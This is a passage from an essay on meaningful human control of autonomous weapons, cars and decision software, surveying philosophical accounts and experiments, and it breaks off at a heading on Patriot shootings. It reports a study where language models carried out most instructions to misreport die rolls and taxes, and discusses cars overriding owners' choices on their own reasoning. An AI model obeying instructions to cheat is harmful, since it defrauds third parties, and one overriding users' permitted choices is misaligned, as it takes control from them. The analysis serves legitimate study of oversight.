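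The second condition is that the process must be the person's own. She must believe, on appropriate evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, since she knows that the method is random and can't blame the coin. Someone acting on beliefs implanted by brainwashing does not meet it.

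Fischer and Ravizza focused mainly on processes inside a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend their theory by treating an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. The requirement that the process respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and the requirement that it be someone's own becomes the tracing condition. On their account, meaningful human control requires both.

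### Tracking reasons and facts

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a man is watching a Wimbledon final on television and leaves to make coffee when Federer is close to beating Nadal. While he is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The man comes back, sees Federer serving for that match, and turns off the television, sure that Federer has won. Play later resumes and Federer wins. The man's belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but he did not know that Federer had won, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

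A weapon's sensors can be right by luck in the same way. To track whether children are near a target, they must report children when, and only when, children are there, across a range of situations. By this standard, the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow does not track wolves, even if it is never shown a husky in the snow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that tracking need not be perfect, and that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

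The condition requires the system to respond to people's moral reasons as well as track the facts. If a commander would call off an attack because children had arrived, the weapon should not attack once they arrive. If the figures at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons may change, and the weapon's behaviour should change accordingly.

The reasons a system must respond to can belong to designers, legislators or anyone else in the chain, not just the operator. A car can therefore be under human control even if it won't stop in the fast lane when its operator wants it to. Changes to the machine's surroundings can also help satisfy the condition. For example, a car that can't cope with cyclists may satisfy it if a city gives the car a separate lane without cyclists.

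A system can be under meaningful human control and still behave unacceptably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to the reasons he actually has, so they count it as under his control, and he is clearly guilty.

### Tracing outcomes to a person

A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it hits someone, but she is still responsible if she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Her responsibility traces back to that choice. If somebody secretly drugged her tea, he is responsible instead.

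With complex machines, finding a responsible person may mean considering many people. Pilots normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. A pilot ought to check beforehand that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he should. If he doesn't and later can't avoid a collision, he may be responsible for it. But he also has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and the fault may be theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

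The tracing condition requires at least one person in this chain to be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. It isn't enough for these two kinds of understanding to be split between people. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know they will have to answer for it but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody intends misuse, but no one is in a position to prevent a disaster, and the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

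Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that an army can avoid this by following NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets, as some people think. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether her staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. She would not gain the knowledge to judge these things just by being ordered to take responsibility for them.

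### A car that changes hands

Both conditions can fail in cars that alternate between human and automated driving, even with a driver at the wheel. In 2016, a man died when his car, which was driving itself, mistook a large white lorry for part of the sky. The car's design depended on him to watch the road and take over when necessary, but he did not brake.

In one sense the car tracked his intentions throughout, because it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car did not track that intention. It failed to recognise the lorry, and it did not slow down and pull over when he was inattentive. Tracing is also doubtful if a manufacturer understands the limits of its software while the driver, who is supposed to answer for the car, overestimates both the software and his own ability to take over in time.

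According to Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the tracking condition for cases like this. They place reasons on a scale from "proximal", such as wanting to steer left now, to "distal", such as wanting to get home safely or the purposes behind traffic law. They suggest that a car should act on a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and that it should follow the most proximal of the reasons that pass this test.

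In their example, Lucy is on her way home in an automated car and decides to drive for a while. The car lets her. A few minutes later it detects something blocking the road and notices that she isn't slowing down, so it takes back control to avoid a crash. The car overrides her driving to serve her goal of getting home. On this account, more automation can mean more human control, which you wouldn't conclude from checking whether a human is in the loop or from SAE's levels of automation.

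The rule would sometimes go wrong. If Lucy swerved across a solid white line to avoid a child, a car that ranked traffic rules above her steering might keep her in her lane. If the obstruction were a plastic bag, the car would have taken over needlessly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an illustration, and a different one could give drivers more say. They admit that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track, so someone must make a moral decision before an engineer can use the tracking condition.

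### Whose reasons count

Kozlovski discusses a proposal by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp for making part of that decision. Motivating reasons are the ones people act on, and normative reasons are the ones that actually count in favour of an act. The two can differ, as when someone carries an umbrella all day because of a wrong forecast. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons. This fits the theory of guidance control, since an addict has motives for taking a drug but lacks the ability to act on the good reasons for stopping.

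A car that tracked only good reasons would refuse to help its owner flatten a neighbour's flower bed, which seems fine. But Kozlovski also imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The car would have good reasons to refuse, but most people would then say that the owner had lost control of it. It would resemble Yampolskiy's car that drives its passenger to the gym. One proposed solution is to fix in advance which moral questions a car may consider, so that it keeps off lawns except in emergencies but never refuses a destination on moral grounds, though someone would still have to choose those questions.

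Normative reasons also make it harder to say who is in control. On a utilitarian view, the fact that braking would save a pedestrian gives the driver, the designer and the transport minister the same reason to want the car to brake. When the car brakes, it responds to a reason all three share, so tracking cannot show which of them is responsible for what the car does. The simplest fix is to use the tracing condition to assign responsibility and tracking only to judge how well the car behaves. But tracking then looks less like an account of human control and more like a standard of good performance, which a capability-focused framework could include.

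### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons often fail to pick out one option, as in Tasioulas's example of choosing between a career in teaching and one in surgery. Neither career may be better, but they are not exactly equal either, because if they were, it would make sense to choose by tossing a coin.

Such choices can also be public. When soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages, their commanding officer may be able to negotiate with them or punish them, and justice, speed, deterrence and reconciliation favor different responses. A program could give each consideration a number and add them up, but the total would be falsely precise because there is no unit of justice. More data or computing power would not solve this problem. If several responses are reasonable, it is unclear what a system would have to do to track the officer's reasons.

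Tracing faces the same difficulty. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another when the reasons favour neither, and lists the first patient's age as the basis for its recommendation. The doctor can confirm that age was a legitimate consideration, but other considerations favoured the second patient, and she can't tell him why they counted for less. Kozlovski distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. The doctor might still be accountable, meaning that people could fairly blame her if the program had used a plainly bad reason. It is harder to see how she could justify the choice to the second patient, or how the choice could express her own values.

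A program could decline to recommend anything in such cases, but it might be of little use if they are common. It could adopt a more exact definition of, say, medical need, although that would be somewhat arbitrary. Or a person could choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when reasons run out, people can give themselves a new reason for an option by committing to it. Kozlovski leaves open whether any of these approaches would work in practice.

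The tracking condition can probably survive in a weaker form. A system could satisfy it by choosing only among options that the reasons allow, and by changing its choice if new facts rule that option out. Choosing among the allowed options is the kind of choice that Tasioulas thinks people benefit from making themselves, although the second patient might reasonably prefer a lottery to a doctor's personal commitment.

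### Control with no one present

The phrase "meaningful human control" can be read in other ways. "Meaningful" might describe the person, so that someone who cannot read an X-ray would not count as controlling a program that does. It might also describe what people control, such as the standards for judging beauty or a good employee. The "human" could be a designer, an operator or a government. It could also be the person whom the machine affects, such as a cyclist who used to make eye contact with drivers at a junction and can't tell whether a driverless car has detected her. "Control" could cover the data a system learns from, the information it receives, what it may do with its conclusions, or whether anyone uses it.

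Most of these readings are compatible, since different people can have different kinds of control at the same time.

A more troubling possibility is that "human" might describe a style of control and not the controller, as when chess commentators call a computer's move "human". The tracking condition allows this. The algorithm in the second courtroom gives the sentences a good judge would give. If it would also change them for the same reasons a good judge would, it tracks human moral reasons very well, even though no person takes part in the sentencing. The tracing condition requires a person, but that person might be a designer who understood the program and accepted responsibility for it years ago. If the woman had a complaint about the algorithm, meeting both conditions doesn't resolve it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could add a further condition, since they call theirs only necessary,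 but their current account does much more to secure responsibility than respect.

### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that control over a weapon is meaningful only if it secures three roles for human beings.

The first is the "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or excessive damage. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a soldier would easily avoid.

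The second is the "accountability attractor", meaning that somebody must meet the legal conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks international law, so that there is no responsibility gap. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that the state could instead pay for the damage whether or not anyone was at fault. They argue that compensation repairs a loss but does not declare, as a criminal trial does, that someone did wrong. Naming a general as liable for the seven wrongful deaths caused by the autonomous system would therefore not satisfy them.

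The third is the "moral agency enactor", which requires that people, not machines, make the decisions that affect the life, physical integrity and property of anyone in the conflict, including enemy soldiers.

How much human control is needed depends on the weapon. An operator who can intervene may be enough for a system that shoots down incoming shells and missiles, but with a fast offensive weapon, that power might become a formality. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want a high level of control by default, with exceptions only where states agree that less is enough for a particular weapon and use.

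This account explains clearly why people should be involved, but the third role builds the argument from respect into the definition of control. Someone who thinks that attacking people with artillery shows them no more respect than attacking them with a robot will not accept this reason for calling a weapon outside human control. A defender of human control also cannot use the definition to support the argument, because the definition already assumes the argument's conclusion.

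### Limits set before launch

Wood thinks many definitions of human control are too strict. A definition that requires control over each individual attack as it happens would exclude every off-the-loop weapon, including some missile defences that armies have used for decades and that few people object to. It would also exclude cyber defences that have to act faster than anyone can supervise. He calls such definitions "bans in disguise". The campaign group Human Rights Watch has openly said that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control.

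A definition isn't faulty just because it would prohibit some weapons, since any requirement worth having will exclude something. His point about missile defences is better, because people who accept those systems can't consistently insist on control over every attack. But they could limit the requirement to attacks on human beings, or allow exceptions as Amoroso and Tamburrini do.

Wood proposes instead that people control a weapon by limiting it in advance. A weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also choose when and where to use a weapon, set it to switch off after an hour, and specify what it may attack. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it at night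 when farmers have put their machinery away. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them, and argues that people should exercise control in the policy loop. His argument does not cover weapons that keep learning after launch.

Wood argues against the tracking condition with the example of his office thermostat, which he counts as under his control even though it can't respond to his colleague's illness. He also imagines someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. Wood thinks the shooter has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with criminal negligence, even though the shooter can't tell where the bullets will land.

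The gun example does not quite support his conclusion. The shooter controls whether the gun fires but not whom it hits, and a person standing nearby would care mostly about whom it hits. Similarly, a commander can control when and where a weapon operates without controlling whom it kills. Tight limits can make these two kinds of control almost the same, as with a weapon that searches one empty field for ten minutes. As the area and time grow, controlling when and where the weapon operates gives the commander less control over whom it kills.

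Wood is also closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven than he suggests. All three agree that nobody has to be present when a weapon fires and that people can control it by changing where it operates. Their remaining disagreement is partly about the word "control". Wood uses it for a power that people can exercise badly, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a kind of control that depends on whether the whole arrangement responds to the reasons that matter.

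### Control as reaching one's own goals

Control can also be defined as people's ability to set their own goals and reach them. On this definition, people can lose control even when every machine works as instructed, a possibility that the other accounts miss. The workers in Danaher's warehouse can lose it to software that does exactly what its owners want, and the gambler can lose it when his car follows his instructions and helps him ruin a plan he may have cared about for years.

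The definition is so broad, though, that a broken leg or a recession also counts as a loss of control. It mostly measures how well people's lives are going by their own standards, and a harm-focused framework could cover much of that if it included more than deaths and injuries. The part about setting goals is more distinctive, because someone whose phone gradually leads her to want only what it can supply might reach all her goals and still have lost something.

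### One weapon under five definitions

The Israeli Harpy NG is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, it can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours and attack them without anyone intervening after launch. It has little ability to detect what else is nearby.

Suppose a crew launches a radar-seeking munition over an inhabited coast and can't call it back. In the seventh hour, the enemy drives a mobile radar into a school playground, and the munition attacks it. In a second case, the crew launches the same type of munition for ten minutes over open sea, where the only radar is on an enemy warship they have already identified. The table shows how each definition would probably classify the two launches.

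| What control requires | Nine hours over the coast | Ten minutes over the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over each attack | Not under control | Probably under control |
| Tracking and tracing | Not under control, if the commander wants to spare the school | Under control, if the commander understands the weapon |
| Three human roles | Not under control | Not under control by default, though states could agree an exception |
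| Limits set before launch | Under control, but used carelessly | Under control |
| Ability to set and reach one's own goals | Depends on whether the goals are the army's or the villagers' | Under the army's control |

Amoroso and Tamburrini single out this munition as a worrying case because a launch that was acceptable at first may become unacceptable hours later. They would say that control was missing when it was launched over the coast. Wood could agree that the launch was wrong, but he would call it a bad use of control.

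The munition responds to radar signals and not to children, so it can't carry out a commander's wish to spare the school. It does everything wanted by a commander who doesn't care about the school. By the reasoning that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply to unlawful attacks, the tracking condition then has the odd result that only the callous commander has meaningful control. This makes some sense if the definition is meant to identify who is responsible, since he is guilty of much more. But it would be perverse to prefer his launch because a human was in control of it.

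### Whether the disagreement matters

People also disagree about what harm and fairness are, but they still count both as values. They can disagree about whether a burglar who reads someone's diary and leaves no trace has harmed her. Enemark and the supporters of Arkin's robots disagree about whether to compare a machine with soldiers as they are or as they could be, and so about whether the machine reduces harm. Similarly, three friends can split a restaurant bill equally, by what each ate, or by what each can afford, and a case can be made that each way is fair.

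Such concepts remain useful because people who disagree about hard cases still agree about many easy ones. The friends would all think it unfair to charge the whole bill to whoever left early. Similarly, Article 36, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Amoroso and Tamburrini, and Wood all deny that pressing a button when a computer prompts it is enough for human control. Most of their definitions would also allow the short flight over the sea, at least under some conditions.

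However, the comparison only partly answers the critics. People who disagree about the diary can still agree on how many people a bomb has killed, whereas the accounts of control conflict over an existing weapon that works as designed. If a treaty required only "meaningful human control", the munition's crew could not tell from it whether they were allowed to launch the weapon over the coast.

Human control can be described more precisely than they think. Wood and his opponents could agree that the crew controls where and when the munition searches, and that nobody controls whether it attacks a radar beside a school. Nyholm's dimensions of control would let them describe the situation in more detail. They would still disagree about whether someone must control that attack, but this is a moral disagreement that a better definition would not end.

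A precise definition of human control can leave out what matters to anyone who thinks that control is valuable in itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it largely by asking what it takes for somebody to be responsible, and Amoroso and Tamburrini by asking what prevents disasters, supports prosecutions and protects dignity. If a machine's users could secure all of that in some other way, these definitions would give them no further reason to want control.

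## Experiments and surveys on how people value and use control

Economists can test whether people want control for its own sake by measuring how much money they will give up to keep it. But someone who refuses to hand over a decision may simply expect to decide better than anyone else would. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment in which a participant could make a decision that affected her own earnings and a partner's, or let the partner make it. She stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make for her to hand the decision over. At that minimum, she considered two gambles equally good, one in which she kept the decision and one in which the partner took it and made exactly that much effort.

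Later, the participant saw the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with nothing to decide, and named the sure sum each was worth to her. She had treated the gambles as equally good in the first part, so if she cared only about money, the two sums should have matched. Suppose instead that she valued the lottery in which she had kept the decision at $10 and the other at $12 (invented figures). In the first part, she was then in effect giving up $2 to keep the decision. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

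"Intrinsic" has a weaker meaning here than "non-instrumental" does in philosophy. The participant may have kept the decision because she enjoys deciding, or because she would be angry with herself if she trusted a partner and lost. In either case, a philosopher would say that she valued control for its effect on her feelings. Also, the partner was a person, so the result concerns control in general rather than control over machines.

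### A very small amount of control

People also accept a machine's predictions more readily if they can change them a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, paid participants to predict how well real high-school students had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, and the researchers told them that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

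The first study had 288 participants. Only 32% of those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. The participants who could make these limited changes also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them relied on the model.

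A second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control was enough. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 47% chose to use the model. Of those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Participants who chose the model used only part of the adjustment they were allowed. On average, those allowed 10 percentiles moved the predictions by 5, and those allowed 2 moved them by 1.3.

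Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people dislike errors they can't correct, which would mean participants wanted control as a means to accuracy. But being able to move a prediction by 2 percentiles helps little when the average error is 17.5, so perhaps they wanted some say regardless of what it achieved. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each participant saw only one limit. Someone offered 2 percentiles, with nothing to compare it with, may not have noticed how little it was. In a further study, people also preferred another participant's predictions when they could modify them, so the preference isn't limited to machines.

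In a third study, with 818 people, some participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged in the first round, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more willing to use a model again.

This finding is useful to anyone who wants people to rely on good software, but a little worrying for defenders of human control, because a company could win users over with a slider that does almost nothing. Those users would have something close to nominal control, in which a person formally decides but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to decide otherwise. If people are as content with 2 percentiles as with 10, their contentment is a poor guide to how much control they have.

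### Machines that decide about life and liberty

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked people in the United States and Canada about decisions that could kill someone or keep them in prison, where the stakes are higher than losing a bonus over a bad test-score prediction. Each participant read about either a human or a machine making the decision, then rated how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make it, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). The table gives the average ratings in the first four studies and the number of participants in each, counted before the researchers excluded those who had misread the story.

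| Decision | Participants | Human decider | Machine decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child, who dies | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the driving and parole studies, participants did not learn how any decision turned out, so they may have rated the machine lower because they expected it to decide badly. The surgery and drone stories partly address this problem because the human and the machine make the same choice with the same result. Participants still preferred the human, though they rated the doctor and the colonel just below the middle of the scale.

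The surgery and drone stories are also slanted in describing the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having a great capacity for it. That wording probably influenced some answers, but it can't fully explain the differences, because the driving and parole studies found larger ones without it.

Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines lack a complete mind. In three of the four studies, participants also rated how well the decider could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear. They gave the machines much lower scores, especially for feeling. These ratings statistically accounted for some of the difference in acceptability in the parole case and most of it in the surgery and drone cases. Their explanation resembles the premise in the argument from respect that a machine cannot understand what its decision means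 for the person it affects.

However, the ratings show only that the two judgements are correlated. Disliking the idea of a machine deciding may make people less willing to credit it with a mind. In a later study, Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, but participants did not become more willing to let it decide. This result is a problem for the theory, unless the participants never believed that the machine could feel.

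### When the machine does well

Opposition to machines making decisions persists when the machine does well, but it can weaken. In two studies by Bigman and Gray, one military and one medical, the decision turned out well, and participants still found it less acceptable for a machine to have made it. But after a single good result, a participant could still think that the machine had been lucky and would do worse than a doctor over a hundred operations, in which case she would be worried about harm rather than control.

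One study comes closer to testing whether people still oppose machine decisions when the machine is safer. It described the machine as more expert than people, which made participants more willing to let it decide, but only when the description made the advantage especially obvious. Participants were also less averse when the machine only gave advice and a human made the final decision.

None of these participants had to give anything up to keep the human. In the invented example of the 1,000 air strikes, letting the colonel decide meant that three more villagers would die. Rating a colonel above a computer doesn't show that a participant would accept those deaths to keep human control. She might give control a great deal of weight or use it only to break ties.

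People often object even to machines that only advise them, so losing control is not their only objection. Myers and Everett, in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to judge an act by its overall consequences even if it sacrifices someone, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. According to Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI’s role in moral decision-making, study finds*, people preferred human advisers even when the machine gave the same advice. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, the researchers say that trust depends both on a system's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses.

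At least two attitudes seem to be involved. People are more comfortable when a human makes the final decision, which looks like a preference for control. They also distrust machines as moral reasoners, and would presumably distrust a cold-hearted human consultant for similar reasons. Researchers can't separate these attitudes with a survey that only covers whether machines should make moral decisions.

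### Delegation and cheating

Control can also affect how people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which participants saw a die roll and reported the number, earning one cent for each point they reported. Over ten rolls, an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who always reported a 6 earned 60.

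In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report die rolls on their own or to have a machine report them. Those with a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some told it exactly what to report for each number on the die. Others chose one of three sets of examples to train it on, showing honest reports, occasional cheating or constant cheating. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

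| How the participant reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine a rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | 50% |
| Set the dial | 15% |

The 15% honesty figure for the dial exaggerates how much more people cheat when they can give vaguer instructions. Köbis and colleagues counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But people do seem to cheat more with vaguer instructions, because the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers that people or machines reported, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

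In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates to the people in the first study who had no choice.

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make it morally easier to cheat. A person who writes a rule that turns a 2 into a 6 has to state the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The person with the dial keeps some control, because the machine does roughly what she wants, but she never has to judge whether to make a particular false report. This gives some support to Nyholm's idea that people should stay in charge of what they delegate, and suggests that their own conduct may suffer if they don't.

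The researchers also compared human and machine assistants by asking 390 people to write instructions for both and paying 975 others to carry them out. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second game, participants declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%, a small difference.

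The assistants differed much more. Across the two games, human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while four language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Warnings reduced cheating, but in the die game three of the four models still usually cheated unless the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions. All four models, which include GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current models.

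The results for human assistants support control in a different way from those for the bonus-seeking participants in the earlier experiments. A person given an order can refuse it, and many do, even when strangers and small sums are involved. Replacing that person with an obedient machine removes a check on whoever gives the orders. This benefit is instrumental, and someone focused on harm could count it too, since the tax authority or the charity loses money when people cheat. It also has limits. An assistant who follows their conscience in the die game does the right thing, but soldiers who act on their own feelings sometimes mistreat prisoners, which is why Arkin wanted robots.

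After trying the task themselves and delegating it to people and machines, 74% of participants, including most of those who cheated, preferred to do it themselves in future. This preference is surprisingly strong given that the task was dull and the stakes were low, but the researchers did not test how much participants would pay to do the task themselves.

### Does a human in the loop improve decisions?

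*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks such as classifying images and spotting fake reviews. Of the available experiments, these bear most directly on whether an officer would make an autonomous weapon safer by supervising it.

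The researchers combined the results using Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0 means no difference, and 0.5 is usually considered medium-sized. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

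The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54), although still better than the person's. If air strikes followed this pattern, an officer who reviewed every target of the autonomous system would cause more wrongful deaths than she prevented, as the critics of human control suspect. The total would fall between the system's own 7 and the crews' 10.

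In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers tested bird pictures with an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The people judging hotel reviews had little idea when the AI was wrong, so they overruled it when it was right.

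The comparisons count less against Lange's proposal, under which people defer to a reliable machine unless they have a specific reason not to. In over 95% of the human–AI systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision in every case. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. They showed a small average improvement over the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

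Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks that required choosing among fixed options. It slightly improved performance on tasks such as writing or making images, though that gain could be due to chance. Most arguments about human control concern decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon or grant parole, so the result for choosing among options is the relevant one. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

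### Learning when to trust the machine

The participants in these experiments may have had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, people had one session with no practice, made about 30 decisions and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

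Berger and colleagues compared how human-AI combinations performed with and without feedback, measured against the better of the person and the AI alone. The combination tended to do worse without feedback (*g* = −0.17) and better with it (*g* = 0.12), but neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was clearer when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation may persuade people whether or not the AI is right, and they can learn to tell when the AI is right only if somebody gives them the correct answers.

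None of the experiments varied only feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do this. It is too early to conclude either that human supervision is useless when the machine is better or that training would fix it.

Even if feedback does help, some of the people whose control matters most may never get it. A radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy whether a shadow was cancer, but an officer who approves a strike may never learn who was in the house. A parole board hears about prisoners who reoffend after release but cannot find out what those it kept in prison would have done if released. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A requirement for human control might therefore do more good in hospitals than in war, although campaigners have generally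 pressed for it more in war.

### Choosing on a budget

Surveys often measure whether people support or oppose autonomous weapons, but this reveals little about how much control people want or what they would give up for it. In *Autonomous military systems beyond human control*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) asked 1,980 Australians to choose features to improve two machines, a submarine that clears mines and a drone that can drop bombs. The budget was too small for every feature, so choosing more of one thing meant having less of another.

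When asked directly, a third of participants opposed autonomous military systems. Yet this group chose different combinations of features, with varying amounts of human control, rather than uniformly demanding a human in the loop. Their choices seemed to depend on the context, their concerns about the particular technology and their other values.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that concentrating on human control might overlook other things the public cares about, including whether a system is reliable and whether people can verify what it does and retrieve it. Reliability is separate from control, but verification and retrieval are closer to it than this conclusion suggests, because control includes the power to understand a machine and to stop it. An Australian who spends her budget on verifying and retrieving the drone instead of on an operator is arguably choosing a different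 kind of control.

The exercise also assumes that the machine will be built. A participant who thinks no drone should ever choose whom to bomb can only pick the features she finds least bad, and she cannot use her budget to show that she treats human control as an absolute limit. She could at least say so if researchers asked her directly.

### From wanting control to having a claim to it

Evidence that people want something does not show that it is morally valuable. Even if a large survey found that patients would pay extra for a surgeon of their own race, that would not show that matching patients and surgeons by race has moral value. A preference for human control is not obviously a prejudice, but it could come from habit, pride or unfamiliarity with machines. An experiment that measures the strength of this preference does not establish whether it is justified.

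It also matters who bears the loss when someone keeps control. Participants in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues gave up their own money to keep a decision, and people are usually free to spend their own money on things that others consider pointless. But when an army keeps its officers in charge even though a machine would kill fewer civilians, other people die as a result. The officers' willingness to pay for control with their own money would not justify those deaths.

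The experiments can support a claim about well-being. If a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, or when she is satisfied with how she makes her decisions, then taking control away from her makes her life worse in one way, even if the machine decides better. Dietvorst and colleagues found that kind of satisfaction even in a task as trivial as predicting test scores. But this argument mostly supports control over a person's own affairs. It also implies that a slider with no effect is as good as a working one, provided she never finds out. Anyone who finds this unacceptable, as Tasioulas found putting a happiness drug in the water supply, must think that control has value beyond the satisfaction it gives.

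Surveys are also relevant to legitimacy, which has two senses. In the first, an institution is legitimate if people accept its authority, which surveys can measure fairly directly. Participants gave the parole computer an average rating of 1.80 out of 5, and if a government ignored such a response, prisoners, victims and voters might not accept the computer's decisions. Danaher uses the word in the second sense, to mean the right to coerce people. A secret algorithm could lack that right even if people were happy with it. People's objections still matter in this sense too, because citizens of a democracy are entitled to a say in how the state makes decisions about them. That entitlement is a reason for the government to consult them before it installs the computer, but not a reason to reject the computer if they want it after hearing the evidence.

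The experiments also bear on the thought experiments about judges and algorithms that reach identical verdicts, which rely on a feeling that the second woman has a complaint. A sceptic might suspect that only philosophers have this feeling. Bigman and Gray's results make that less likely, at least for people in the United States and Canada, but they do not show whether people are responding to something morally important or just to a strange new machine. Asking people about the foreign judge on the video link as well would help to separate these two explanations.

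## Human control in systems already in use

In the experiments on human–AI teams, volunteers typically checked a machine's answers in a single session with little at stake. Soldiers, test drivers and officials have done similar work with real consequences, some of them for decades. After some of the worst failures, investigators have established who formally made the decision, what that person knew and how long they had to decide. Without those details, nobody can tell real control from nominal control, because a person approves the decision in both cases.

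Investigators mostly study disasters, though, and nobody writes an accident report when an operator notices something odd on the screen and holds fire. The record is therefore useful for learning how control fails, but much less useful for estimating how often it does.

### Two Patriot shootings

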